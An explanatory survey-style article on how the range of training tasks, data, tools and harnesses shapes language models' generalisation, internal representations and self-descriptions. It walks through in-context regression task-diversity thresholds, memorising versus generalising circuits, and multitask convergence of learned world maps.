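# How the range of inputs and environments affects what AI systems learn and how they describe themselves

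## What a model is trained on, shown and allowed to use

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. A language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Chat assistants run on language models. Many of these assistants can now also read images, run code, browse the web and keep files.

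What an assistant can do depends on its weights, which its training examples shaped, and on the input it receives and the actions it can take. Researchers widen or narrow the range of examples, inputs or actions and measure the effects on the model's abilities, the activity inside the network, and how the model describes itself.

### Where range can vary

The theory of decision-making has a notation that keeps these influences apart. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, starts from an environment, which is anything an agent observes and acts in (a kitchen, a warehouse, a website), and a task *g* that the agent has to do there. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the true state of things, and takes an action $a_t$. The record of all observations and actions so far is its history, $h_t$. A policy is the rule that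 turns history and task into a choice of action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the wavy sign means that the agent draws its action from the probabilities the policy gives.

The range of training data, tasks and environments affects θ. The history and the task correspond to a language model's context, which is everything the model can read at a given moment, including instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. The set of possible actions is separate from both. Zhu holds it fixed for simplicity, but points out that robots differ in their sensors and motors, and software agents in their interfaces and tools. For example, giving a model that can only write chat replies a place to run code changes what it can do next without changing its weights.

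These categories overlap slightly. A tool's output comes back to the model as text, so more tools also mean a richer context, and developers can include records of past tool use in the next round of training. An experiment on one influence therefore has to hold the others constant, which is easier with a small model in a laboratory than with a commercial product.

### How training changes the weights

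A large language model goes through several stages of training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on language models that act, describe the usual order. It begins with pretraining. The weights start out random, and software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and training pushes up the quantity

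$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position *i* and *k* is how many earlier tokens count. Given "seven times eight is fifty-six", each update shifts the weights slightly so that "fifty-six" becomes more probable after the words before it. Nobody has to label anything, so the text can run to trillions of tokens. The result continues text fluently but is not yet much use for answering questions.

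Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, typically instructions paired with good answers. Models learn the format of a tool call at this stage. Fine-tuning also helps establish the persona, which is the character a model speaks as. By default, this is the assistant its developer designed.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training updates the model based on how those answers score. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, it can come from a program that checks answers. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the correct attempts more likely.

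These stages change the weights by very different amounts. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and the later steps. Their mid-training used about 27 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and science. In Granite-3.3, a model with eight billion weights, it changed over 90% of the weights by more than 1%. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of them by that much, and the total distance it moved the weights was about 580 times smaller.

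Reinforcement learning changes nearly all of a network's weights, but many of the changes are too small to show up in published models. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models and found that between 36% and 92% of stored weights were identical before and after reinforcement learning, against typically 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. These weights are stored in only 16 bits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding therefore erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, so a weight of 1.0 stays at 1.0 when training adds 0.001. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports measurements on the 32-bit copy that the training software keeps, where only 0.54% of the weights were unchanged in one run.

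Rounding is only part of the explanation, since Zhu and colleagues also found that five runs from the same starting model, each on different data, tended to change the same weights more often than chance would predict. How far the weights move is also a poor guide to what a model has gained. When Runwal and colleagues skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly, the weights moved about as far as before, but scores on a hard mathematics competition stayed near zero.

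A model's weights do not change during use, but it can still pick up a task from its input, which is called in-context learning. A model shown "sheep → peehs" and "goat → taog" may well reverse "horse" next. When the examples are removed from the context, the model loses what it learned from them, unless software around the model has kept a copy.

### Generalisation, and looking inside a network

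Generalisation is success on cases that training did not include. For example, a model might correctly add 4,817 and 2,366 even though that sum was not in its training data. Generalisation counts as transfer when the new cases come from a different task or environment, as when a robot trained in one kitchen works successfully in another.

A case is out of distribution when the pattern of the training data did not cover it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a clean way to build such cases. The model learns facts in certain sentence templates and is then tested on a familiar fact in a template where that fact never appeared. In SCAN, a toy language of commands, experimenters hold back the verb "jump". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes how models became able to handle the missing verb once their training included more verbs of other kinds. It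 is much harder to tell which cases are out of distribution for commercial models. Their pretraining text covers a considerable share of the internet and vendors often do not disclose it, so an outside tester may be unable to establish that a question was new.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something, such as the list of numbers inside a language model when it reads the word "Paris". Researchers often examine what a representation contains by fitting a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen afterwards to predict some quantity. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate probing with a test from child psychology, in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard and somebody moves it to the green one while he is out. If one probe can decode where the chocolate is and another can decode where Maxi thinks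 it is, the network encodes both.

A powerful probe may learn to solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the answer off the network, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. A probe can also recover information that has no effect on what the model writes. To rule that out, an experimenter has to alter the encoded belief and check whether the model now sends Maxi to the other cupboard.

Representational alignment concerns two networks, and asks how similarly they arrange the same items. Two networks align well if both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "invoice", even when no single unit in one matches a unit in the other. A common score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The experimenter runs the same *n* inputs through both networks and collects the internal activity in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row for each input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

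$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of a matrix. In effect the formula lists how similar every pair of inputs is within each network and then compares the two lists. A score of 1 means the same arrangement.

Runwal and colleagues found scores above 0.998 when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar models' internal representations are. One of the models, LLaMA-3.1, solved 43.1% of a set of held-out mathematics problems before this training and 64.6% after it, so a near-perfect CKA score can accompany a large difference in behaviour. The score also depends on the inputs. In the last layer of Granite-3.3, CKA between the model before and after mid-training was about 0.63 on mathematics prompts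 and about 0.89 on Wikipedia text.

### A million sums or a thousand kinds of problem

Task diversity is the number and spread of distinct tasks in a training set. A large training set can have very little of it. For example, a set of a million sums could cover all 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, with repeats, without ever including a subtraction. A set of a thousand problems of a thousand kinds, such as reading a timetable, scaling up a recipe or checking a proof, is much smaller but far more diverse.

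Diversity is harder to measure than quantity because it is a property of a whole set, not of any one example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it as coverage, or as how little the items in a set resemble one another, and lists several ways to measure it. One is to add up the distances between all pairs of items. That works for sets of equal size, but the million sums form about a million times as many pairs as the thousand problems and could score higher just because there are more of them. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* argues for counting one specific thing, such as the different kinds of word, instead of treating all diversity as a single quantity.

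The cleanest experiments hold the amount of data fixed. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports on small models that learned from the language around individual children. For the same training budget, text from more children's environments made the models better at predicting the pooled speech, but did not improve their grammar test scores as clearly. Runwal and colleagues kept their budget at about 27 billion tokens while they changed the mixture. Mid-training weighted towards mathematics alone raised Granite-3.3's average mathematics score from 8.95 to 36.43 but lowered its score on a set of expert-level science questions from 22.56 to 17.34. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 52.86 on those questions when science had been added to a mixture of mathematics and code, and 35.52 when it had not.

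Neither result isolates the effect of variety. A model trained on science does better at science, and one trained on data from many children's homes does better on a test drawn from many homes. A broad training set helps partly because it is more likely to contain what the test covers. It is harder to determine whether variety also helps with things unlike anything in the training set, and doing so requires experiments that control for how closely the training data matches the test.

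Even with varied data, the amount of data and the length of training matter. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small model that reads text in images rose from 0.67 to 0.78 when its training set grew from one million to five million samples from the same varied pool. In the experiments of *Facts in Stats*, the most diverse training data did best only when training went on long enough, and a moderate level of diversity did best in short training runs.

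### The same weights with a calculator and a notebook

Suppose a shopkeeper reports her takings to a language model every evening, in a new conversation each time, and at the end of June asks for the total since the start of April. If the model has only its weights and the current conversation, it cannot answer, because the earlier figures are not in its context. A calculator would let it add without error, but it would still lack the figures. If it instead had a file that it could write to each evening and read in June, it would have the figures, but it would have to add ninety-one numbers by predicting digits and might well make a mistake. With both the file and the calculator, it could easily look up the figures and add them correctly.

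The model had the same weights in all four cases, so any claim about what it can do needs to specify which case it describes. We also can't measure each tool's contribution separately and add them up, because the calculator helped only when the model also had the notebook.

Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "harness" for the software around a model that builds its prompts, calls the tools, stores its notes and controls what information it receives. The system consists of the weights, harness, context, memory and tools. The textbook links this to a long-standing idea in philosophy that a notebook a person reliably consults serves as memory and should count as part of their thinking. The idea is useful for software even if one doesn't accept it about people, because engineers can add or remove the notebook and run the test again.

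The weights still matter even when a model has tools. A calculator helps only if the model can write a well-formed request to it and uses it when the sum is hard, so two models that score alike without tools may score very differently with them.

Safety scores also depend on how a model is tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns that testing a model on its own mischaracterises one that will work as an agent. A score therefore applies to a particular system under particular conditions, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

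### What a model says about itself

If the shopkeeper disconnects the calculator but leaves it listed as available in the model's instructions, the model will quite likely answer yes when asked whether it can do exact arithmetic. That answer is a self-description, meaning something a model says about its nature, tendencies or abilities. Here it comes from a line in the context, and it is false because the system no longer has a calculator.

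A self-representation is whatever inside a model encodes facts about that model, such as a pattern of activity that tracks whether its current answer is likely to be right. It can differ from the model's self-description. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model's stated confidence and the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens measure different things, and that models mostly overstate their confidence when they have to put it into words. Persona is a further complication, because a company can fine-tune a model to sound formal or witty, and its replies then use "I" in that character.

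Neither a model's self-reports nor an internal record of its own uncertainty would settle whether it is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense that there is something it is like to be it. Researchers generally regard self-reports as weak evidence of consciousness, and a model trained on human writing has learned from many first-person accounts of feeling. A system could also, in principle, monitor itself without experiencing anything. Nor does poor self-monitoring show that a system lacks experience, because most animals do poorly on tests of self-monitoring and plausibly still feel pain.

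## How many training tasks it takes to learn a general method

If experimenters write every task themselves, they know which test tasks are new to the model and can check whether varied training taught it something general. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with a simple kind of statistics problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, and much of the later work builds on their design.

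Each task is a linear regression. The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and the output *y* is a weighted sum of them plus some random noise ε:

$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$$

The list of coefficients *w*, called the task vector, defines the task. When *d* is 1, *w* is the slope of a line through the origin. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads several pairs of *x* and *y* that share the same *w*, then predicts *y* for a new *x*. The model has to work out *w* from those pairs, which is called in-context learning.

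Before training, the experimenters draw a pool of *M* task vectors at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Every training sequence uses one vector from the pool, with fresh inputs and noise. With a pool of 64 vectors, the model can train on millions of different sequences but only 64 tasks, so the experimenters can change the number of tasks without changing the amount of data. They then test the model on vectors from the pool and on new vectors from the same distribution.

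### Memorising the tasks or learning regression

This set-up has two ideal solutions, and both have exact formulas. The memoriser knows the *M* task vectors in the pool and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-S_i/(2\sigma^2)}}{e^{-S_1/(2\sigma^2)} + \dots + e^{-S_M/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the sum of task vector $w_i$'s squared errors on the examples in the context, and σ² is the noise variance. No method does better when every task comes from the pool.

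The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that finds the best-fitting coefficients while pulling them slightly towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of *X* are the example inputs, *y* is the list of their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula contains no task vectors. It is the best method when tasks come from the whole normal distribution.

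Suppose the pool has only two slopes, −1 and +1, and the noise variance is 1. The model is then given two examples, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.0), from a line with slope 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1.25 for slope +1 and 11.25 for slope −1. The memoriser therefore puts about 99.3% of its weight on +1 and estimates a slope of about 0.99. Ridge regression, with a standard normal prior on the slope, gives a slope of 2.5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.42. At *x* = 3, the memoriser predicts about 2.96 and ridge predicts 1.25, while the true value is 1.5.

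More examples improve the ridge estimate but not the memoriser's. If the context repeats the same two examples ten times, the ridge estimate rises to 0.49, while the memoriser's estimate goes to 1.00, the nearest slope it memorised.

The memoriser is more accurate on tasks from the pool. If the true slope is +1 and the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), it predicts 3.00 at *x* = 3, correct to two decimal places, while ridge predicts 2.5. Training uses only tasks from the pool, so it always rewards the memoriser, and it is surprising that any model trained this way learns ridge regression.

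The memoriser would also become good at new tasks if the pool of training tasks were large enough. With one coefficient, twenty or thirty slopes would cover most of the useful range, but a full grid for eight coefficients, with ten values for each, needs 100 million vectors.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues used eight coefficients, up to 16 examples per context and a transformer with eight layers. In their main runs, each model saw 128 million sequences, whatever the size of the pool of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the models closely matched the memoriser, so they did very well on the pool and poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, the models moved towards ridge regression and began to beat the memoriser on new tasks, even though this made them somewhat less accurate on their training tasks.

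The experimenters then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping each pool of tasks the same. For smaller pools, the extra data made the models memorise better, as expected. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra data moved the models closer to ridge. Raventós and colleagues call this reversal the task-diversity threshold.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the models were memorising the many vectors, but only approximately. They built a memoriser that replaces each stored vector with a small cloud of nearby ones, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, in case the models had not had time to memorise, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

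The threshold depends on the difficulty of the task and on the network. It grew in proportion to the number of coefficients, from roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a bigger network can store more tasks.

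### An exact transition in a simpler model

A transformer is too complicated for an exact calculation of when it should generalise. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps only a simplified version of attention, the step in which a transformer compares and combines parts of its input. The model multiplies each example's input by its output and averages the results to get a rough estimate of *w*, which it then corrects with a matrix. Training only has to find that matrix, which is itself a regression problem that Lu and colleagues could solve for large *d*.

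The result depends on κ = *M*/*d*, the number of distinct tasks divided by the input dimension. Lu and colleagues measured generalisation by the gap *g* between the error on new tasks and the error on tasks from the pool. With very long contexts and plenty of training data, the gap becomes

$$g = \begin{cases} C(1-\kappa) & \kappa < 1 \\ 0 & \kappa > 1 \end{cases}$$

where *C* depends on the noise and on the ratio of training data to context length. The gap closes completely at κ = 1. To see why, imagine 50 tasks in a 100-dimensional space. They can span at most half of the dimensions, so training gives the matrix no information about tasks in the other half. The memoriser would need a number of tasks exponential in *d* to close the same gap.

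With shorter contexts and less data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ when κ is large but never reaches zero. Parts of the derivation use plausible shortcuts, but simulations closely matched its predictions. Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers with 20, 40 and 80 input dimensions and found a similar transition, with the gap closing at a κ somewhat below 1.

This transition is different from the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Theirs corresponds to a κ of about 2,000, because they measured the pool size at which more data stops increasing memorisation. A model can do nearly as well on new tasks as on old ones long before that point. In both results, the necessary number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension.

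Real tasks are more alike than random vectors, so it matters whether the transition also occurs when tasks have structure. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used training tasks that varied a lot in some directions and little in others. The transition still occurred, whatever distribution the test tasks came from. More training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks varied in the same directions as the training tasks, but could increase it when the match was poor. A likely reason is that a bigger pool teaches the model more precisely which directions matter in training, which misleads it if the test depends on other directions.

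*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the effect of task diversity does not depend on the transformer architecture, or even on the network learning its own internal features. It attributes much of the effect to the pool of training tasks, because a small random sample of task vectors is lopsided and a larger one comes closer to the same bell curve in every direction.

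*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies tasks whose output is a curved function of a weighted sum of the inputs. It compares a model that applies fixed curved functions to its inputs before attention with one that learns a curve to apply afterwards. A larger pool of training tasks narrowed the gap in performance between old and new tasks for both models, but made the first model worse on the old ones. The first model also needs much longer contexts. With 100 input dimensions, it needs on the order of 10,000 examples to learn the quadratic part of the curve, while the second needs on the order of 100 to learn the whole curve.

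Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated how a linear-attention model changes during training. Some combinations of weights settle quickly and others slowly. If there are fewer training examples than weights, the data leaves some combinations unchanged. In their set-up, every training example has its own task vector, so the calculation cannot separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data.

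### Why long training can bring memorising back

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the finding by Raventós and colleagues that, past the threshold, further training only moves a model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on a task in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. A model that has memorised its training urns works out which of them the balls probably came from. The general solution counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count, so if there are eight types and four of the first twelve balls are red, it gives red a probability of 5/20.

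In all three tasks, models with a medium-sized pool first came close to the general solution, then switched to memorising as training went on. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even models with a large pool drifted slowly towards memorising. This does not directly overturn the regression result, which comes from a different task, and the threshold may well hold for the training lengths that Raventós and colleagues tried. But we can no longer assume that a model past the threshold will stay general however long it is trained.

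Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the model's prediction as a mixture of the two ideal solutions, with odds that change during training:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memoriser})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - C(M)$$

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better the memoriser predicts the training data, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The memoriser has to store every task, so *C* rises with *M*, while the general solution stays the same size. Early in training, *N* is small and the penalty outweighs the evidence for the memoriser, which favours the general solution. As *N* grows, that evidence builds up until it outweighs the penalty.

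Setting the odds to even gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

A bigger pool of tasks raises the penalty *C*, and it lowers the advantage Δ*L* once the pool is dense enough for the two solutions to make similar predictions. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to advantage would make the switch take four times as long. This explains why *N*\* grows faster than the number of tasks. If Δ*L* gets close enough to zero, the switch might never happen.

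The formula has only three adjustable numbers, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs. On the regression task, its predictions accounted on average for 97% of the variation in the transformer's outputs. The complexity term is the weakest part of the account. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it from the compressed file size of each solution's code and data, which may not reflect how hard the solution is for a transformer to implement. They also fitted the formula only to the models' behaviour on training tasks. Still, the account correctly captures the effect of network size, since wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

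### Separate circuits for memorising and generalising

A model whose predictions match ridge regression might not be doing anything like ridge regression internally. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the mechanisms directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their tasks were Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For example, a simple weather model might give a 30% chance of rain after any sunny day. They trained a two-layer transformer on a pool of *K* chains, each with ten states.

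To find which parts of the network mattered, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. They found different circuits for the two strategies. In the general circuit, the first attention layer records which state came before each position. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them. If the current state is "sunny", it looks up what followed earlier sunny days in the same sequence.

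The memorising circuit combines information from across the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. Later parts of the network use this summary to retrieve the chain's transition probabilities from the weights.

The outcome depends on two critical numbers of chains. Below the first, *K*₁\*, the memorising circuit forms before the general one, and the network never learns to handle new chains well. Above it, the general circuit forms first, because more chains slow memorising but barely change how long the general circuit takes to form.

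Between *K*₁\* and the second critical number, *K*₂\*, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. The generalising period grows roughly as 1/(*K*₂\* − *K*)², so halving the distance to *K*₂\* makes it last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues attribute *K*₂\* to limited capacity, since a network with more chains than this could not reliably retrieve any of them. They hypothesise that above *K*₂\* the network keeps generalising indefinitely. No finite training run can confirm this, but the capacity limit is a reason to expect it.

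Generalisation may last in Wurgaft and colleagues' account because memorising brings almost no benefit, whereas in Gibson and colleagues' account it lasts because memorising becomes impossible. Both explanations could be true, but they differ in what they imply for larger networks. Extra capacity should raise *K*₂\*, but it would not make memorising any more useful when the pool already covers the space of tasks densely.

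### A wide spread of tasks

The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the two in a regression problem with ten coefficients. Each task was a vector of these coefficients with length 1, and so a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training tasks from a cap around a fixed pole and varied the angle from the pole to the edge of the cap. The cap covers half the sphere at 90 degrees and all of it at 180 degrees.

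The models trained with caps from 15 to 180 degrees and received new tasks for every sequence, so the number of tasks was effectively unlimited. Models with caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models with wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The transition stayed near 120 degrees regardless of the network's depth, but it moved to about 135 degrees when the outputs were noisy.

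This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. On a ten-dimensional sphere, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the surface and a 135-degree cap over 99%, so the models had trained on tasks from nearly every region before they generalised fully. Still, the opposite pole is 60 degrees from the nearest training task in the 120-degree cap, which is a long way to transfer. Partial transfer also began with much smaller caps. Models trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, already did better at the opposite pole than a method that picks the nearest task in the cap.

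Specialising also helped when contexts were short. Models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, on tasks inside the cap because they had effectively learned what sort of answer to expect and so needed fewer examples. A narrow training set is therefore a reasonable choice for a system that will only meet a narrow range of tasks.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both factors in 480 models, with between 4 and 2,048 training tasks:

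| Training tasks | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Too few | Only the training tasks |
| Many, from a narrow cap | New tasks from the same cap |
| Many, from a wide cap | New tasks anywhere on the sphere |

The number of tasks needed depended on the width of the cap. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some theory for this kind of transfer. It defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks lie in, which are like flat sheets inside a larger space, and proves that diverse training can lead to success in regions where the training distribution had no tasks. Diversity also sped up training in this model, because the network first learned what the tasks had in common and then quickly learned the differences. In *Facts in Stats*, by contrast, the most diverse data helped only after long training, so the effect on speed probably depends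 on how much the tasks share.

### From regression to language models

None of these thresholds can be used to work out how many tasks a language model needs in training. There is no agreed way to divide a body of text into tasks, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. Translating English into Italian could count as one task or as thousands, and it is unclear what would correspond to the input dimension *d*. Levels of a computer game can be counted, but they do not share one simple formula as regression problems do.

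The pools in these experiments also contain each task equally often. In real text, some tasks are very common and others very rare, so a language model might have a general method for common kinds of arithmetic but rely on memorised answers for an obscure board game. It may not make much sense to ask whether the whole model has passed a single threshold.

Language models also mostly see fresh text during training, whereas Lu and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences and, for this reason, expect some of their findings not to carry over. But models can memorise even when trained on fresh data. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues always saw fresh sequences and still memorised when the pool of tasks was small, because the tasks repeated.

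The experiments are more informative about what is possible. They show that a network can learn a general method from a finite set of tasks even when memorising would score better in training, and that more data can make a model worse at new tasks if it only adds examples of the old ones. This is most relevant to fine-tuning, where developers often know which kinds of task they have included and can hold some back.

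To test whether a model has learned a general method, testers need to hold out whole kinds of task, which requires knowing what the model trained on. A model that has memorised the slopes −1 and +1 gets almost everything right on new examples from those two lines, and its weakness appears only when it is tested on a different slope, such as 0.5. Similarly, a model can do well on new questions in a familiar benchmark format either by using a general method or by remembering the format well, and its score won't show which.

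## How the mix of training tasks shapes internal representations

Some researchers look at activity inside the network because test scores cannot always show whether a model has learned a general method. This is easier when all the training tasks concern the same things. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) wrote seven kinds of question about one map of the world, then compared the maps that formed inside models trained on different questions.

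### Learning a map without seeing one

Park placed 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants on a flat map. Each city's name is a random number, so it gives no clue to the city's location. For example, the training line `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` gives the distance between two cities. A small six-layer transformer learns to predict such lines one character at a time. Its training data includes names and answers but no coordinates.

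Park first trained a separate model on each task and recorded its internal activity as it read each city's name. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, then gave a picture of how the model arranged the cities:

| Task | Question | Arrangement after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
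| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline around several cities? | Often a sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate fragments |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None, because the model did not learn the task |

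The details varied with the random starting weights, but each task's typical shape remained recognisable. The shapes barely changed after about the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept rising.

Linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from every model except the one trained on the crossing task. The distance model's thread-like representations therefore contain the map, as the angle model's sheet-like ones do. A probe uses only the directions that best predict a city's position, and the models' representations differed greatly in other directions.

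### Models with no task in common become more alike

Pictures of internal representations are a poor way to compare models, because two networks may have the same arrangement but differ in its rotation or scale. Park therefore used CKA, the alignment score from the first section, which is unaffected by these differences.

If each model represents a city by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' lists of numbers. Suppose the first model puts Lisbon at −2, Madrid at −1 and Tokyo at 3. A second model that puts them at 4, 2 and −6 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it only flips and doubles the arrangement. A third model puts them at −3, 1 and 2, so Madrid is much closer to Tokyo than to Lisbon. Its CKA with the first is still 121/196, or about 0.62, so two models with a middling score can arrange the cities very differently.

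In layer 5, the scores between models trained on different single tasks went as low as 0.48, while every pair of models trained on two tasks scored above 0.84. Models might be similar because they share a task, so Park also averaged only over pairs with no task in common, such as a model trained on distance and triangle area and one trained on inside and perimeter. This average rose substantially from one task to two, then levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 but kept rising with a third task in layer 3.

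These results support the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as one possible reason for their Platonic representation hypothesis, that different networks converge on similar representations of the world.

Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks rather than the quantity of data, but the experiment does not fully separate the two. All the training runs had the same length, but each extra task added a million new examples. A model with three tasks therefore trained on three times as many distinct examples as a model with one, which may explain some of the convergence. Training single-task models on three million examples would help settle this.

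The crossing task gives clearer evidence that the mix matters. When trained on crossing alone, the model stayed near chance accuracy. When Park paired crossing with any one of the other six tasks, the model learned both. Park suggests that the other task leads the model to build a map, which it can then use for crossing. This seems plausible, since a crossing answer is a single yes or no about four cities and reveals little about where any of them lies.

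Park also trained a model on all seven tasks. The principal components of its internal representations showed a recognisable map of the world, without a probe to pick out the right directions.

### Why many tasks favour disentangled representations

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that does well at enough tasks must have a disentangled representation. Such a representation encodes separate facts along perpendicular directions, so that reading one fact does not pick up interference from another. In the paper's example, if a network encodes ripeness in its own direction, a simple readout that learns to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones should also work for mangos.

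In this set-up, *D* numbers describe the true state, such as a fruit's ripeness and calorie content. The network receives only *t* noisy measurements of these numbers, scrambled by a fixed function, and has to answer *N* yes-or-no questions at once. Each question is about which side of a straight boundary the true state lies on. An ideal network gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

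These probabilities contain more information than the bare answers. If the best estimate of the state lies exactly on a boundary, the probability is 50%, and it moves towards 0% or 100% as the estimate moves away. A probability can therefore be converted into a distance:

$$c_i^\top \mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$$

Here μ is the best estimate of the state, $p_i$ is the probability for question *i*, $c_i$ and $b_i$ give the direction and position of the boundary, and σ is the size of the noise. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

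Suppose there are two facts, and σ/√*t* is 0.1. The network gives an 84% probability that the first number is above 0, so its estimate is about one standard deviation above 0, or 0.1. It gives a 16% probability that the second number is above 0.3, so its estimate is about one standard deviation below 0.3, or 0.2. Together, the two probabilities determine the point (0.1, 0.2), while the first alone would leave the second number unknown. In general, it takes at least *D* questions with independent directions to determine all *D* numbers.

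The network computes its probabilities from its internal activity, so this activity must also contain the estimate. Networks usually produce probabilities with an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. The two functions nearly cancel in the formula, so μ is approximately a weighted sum of the internal activity, and a linear probe can recover it. When there are many more questions than facts and the boundaries are randomly oriented, the directions for different facts also become perpendicular.

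The noise is essential to the proof. Without it, the correct probability is always 0% or 100%, however far away the boundary is, so a network could answer perfectly without encoding distances. The proof also assumes an ideal classifier and straight boundaries. Vafidis and colleagues show that small independent errors tend to average out over many tasks, and that gently curved boundaries should work too.

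Their experiments fit the theory. They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, on problems with two underlying facts. They then fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the possible states and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe explained 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% when it had seen all four quarters. Transformers did well once there were as many tasks as facts, while recurrent networks often needed more. Extra noise in training could make up for having fewer tasks. With enough noise, networks trained on three tasks did as well as networks trained on twelve.

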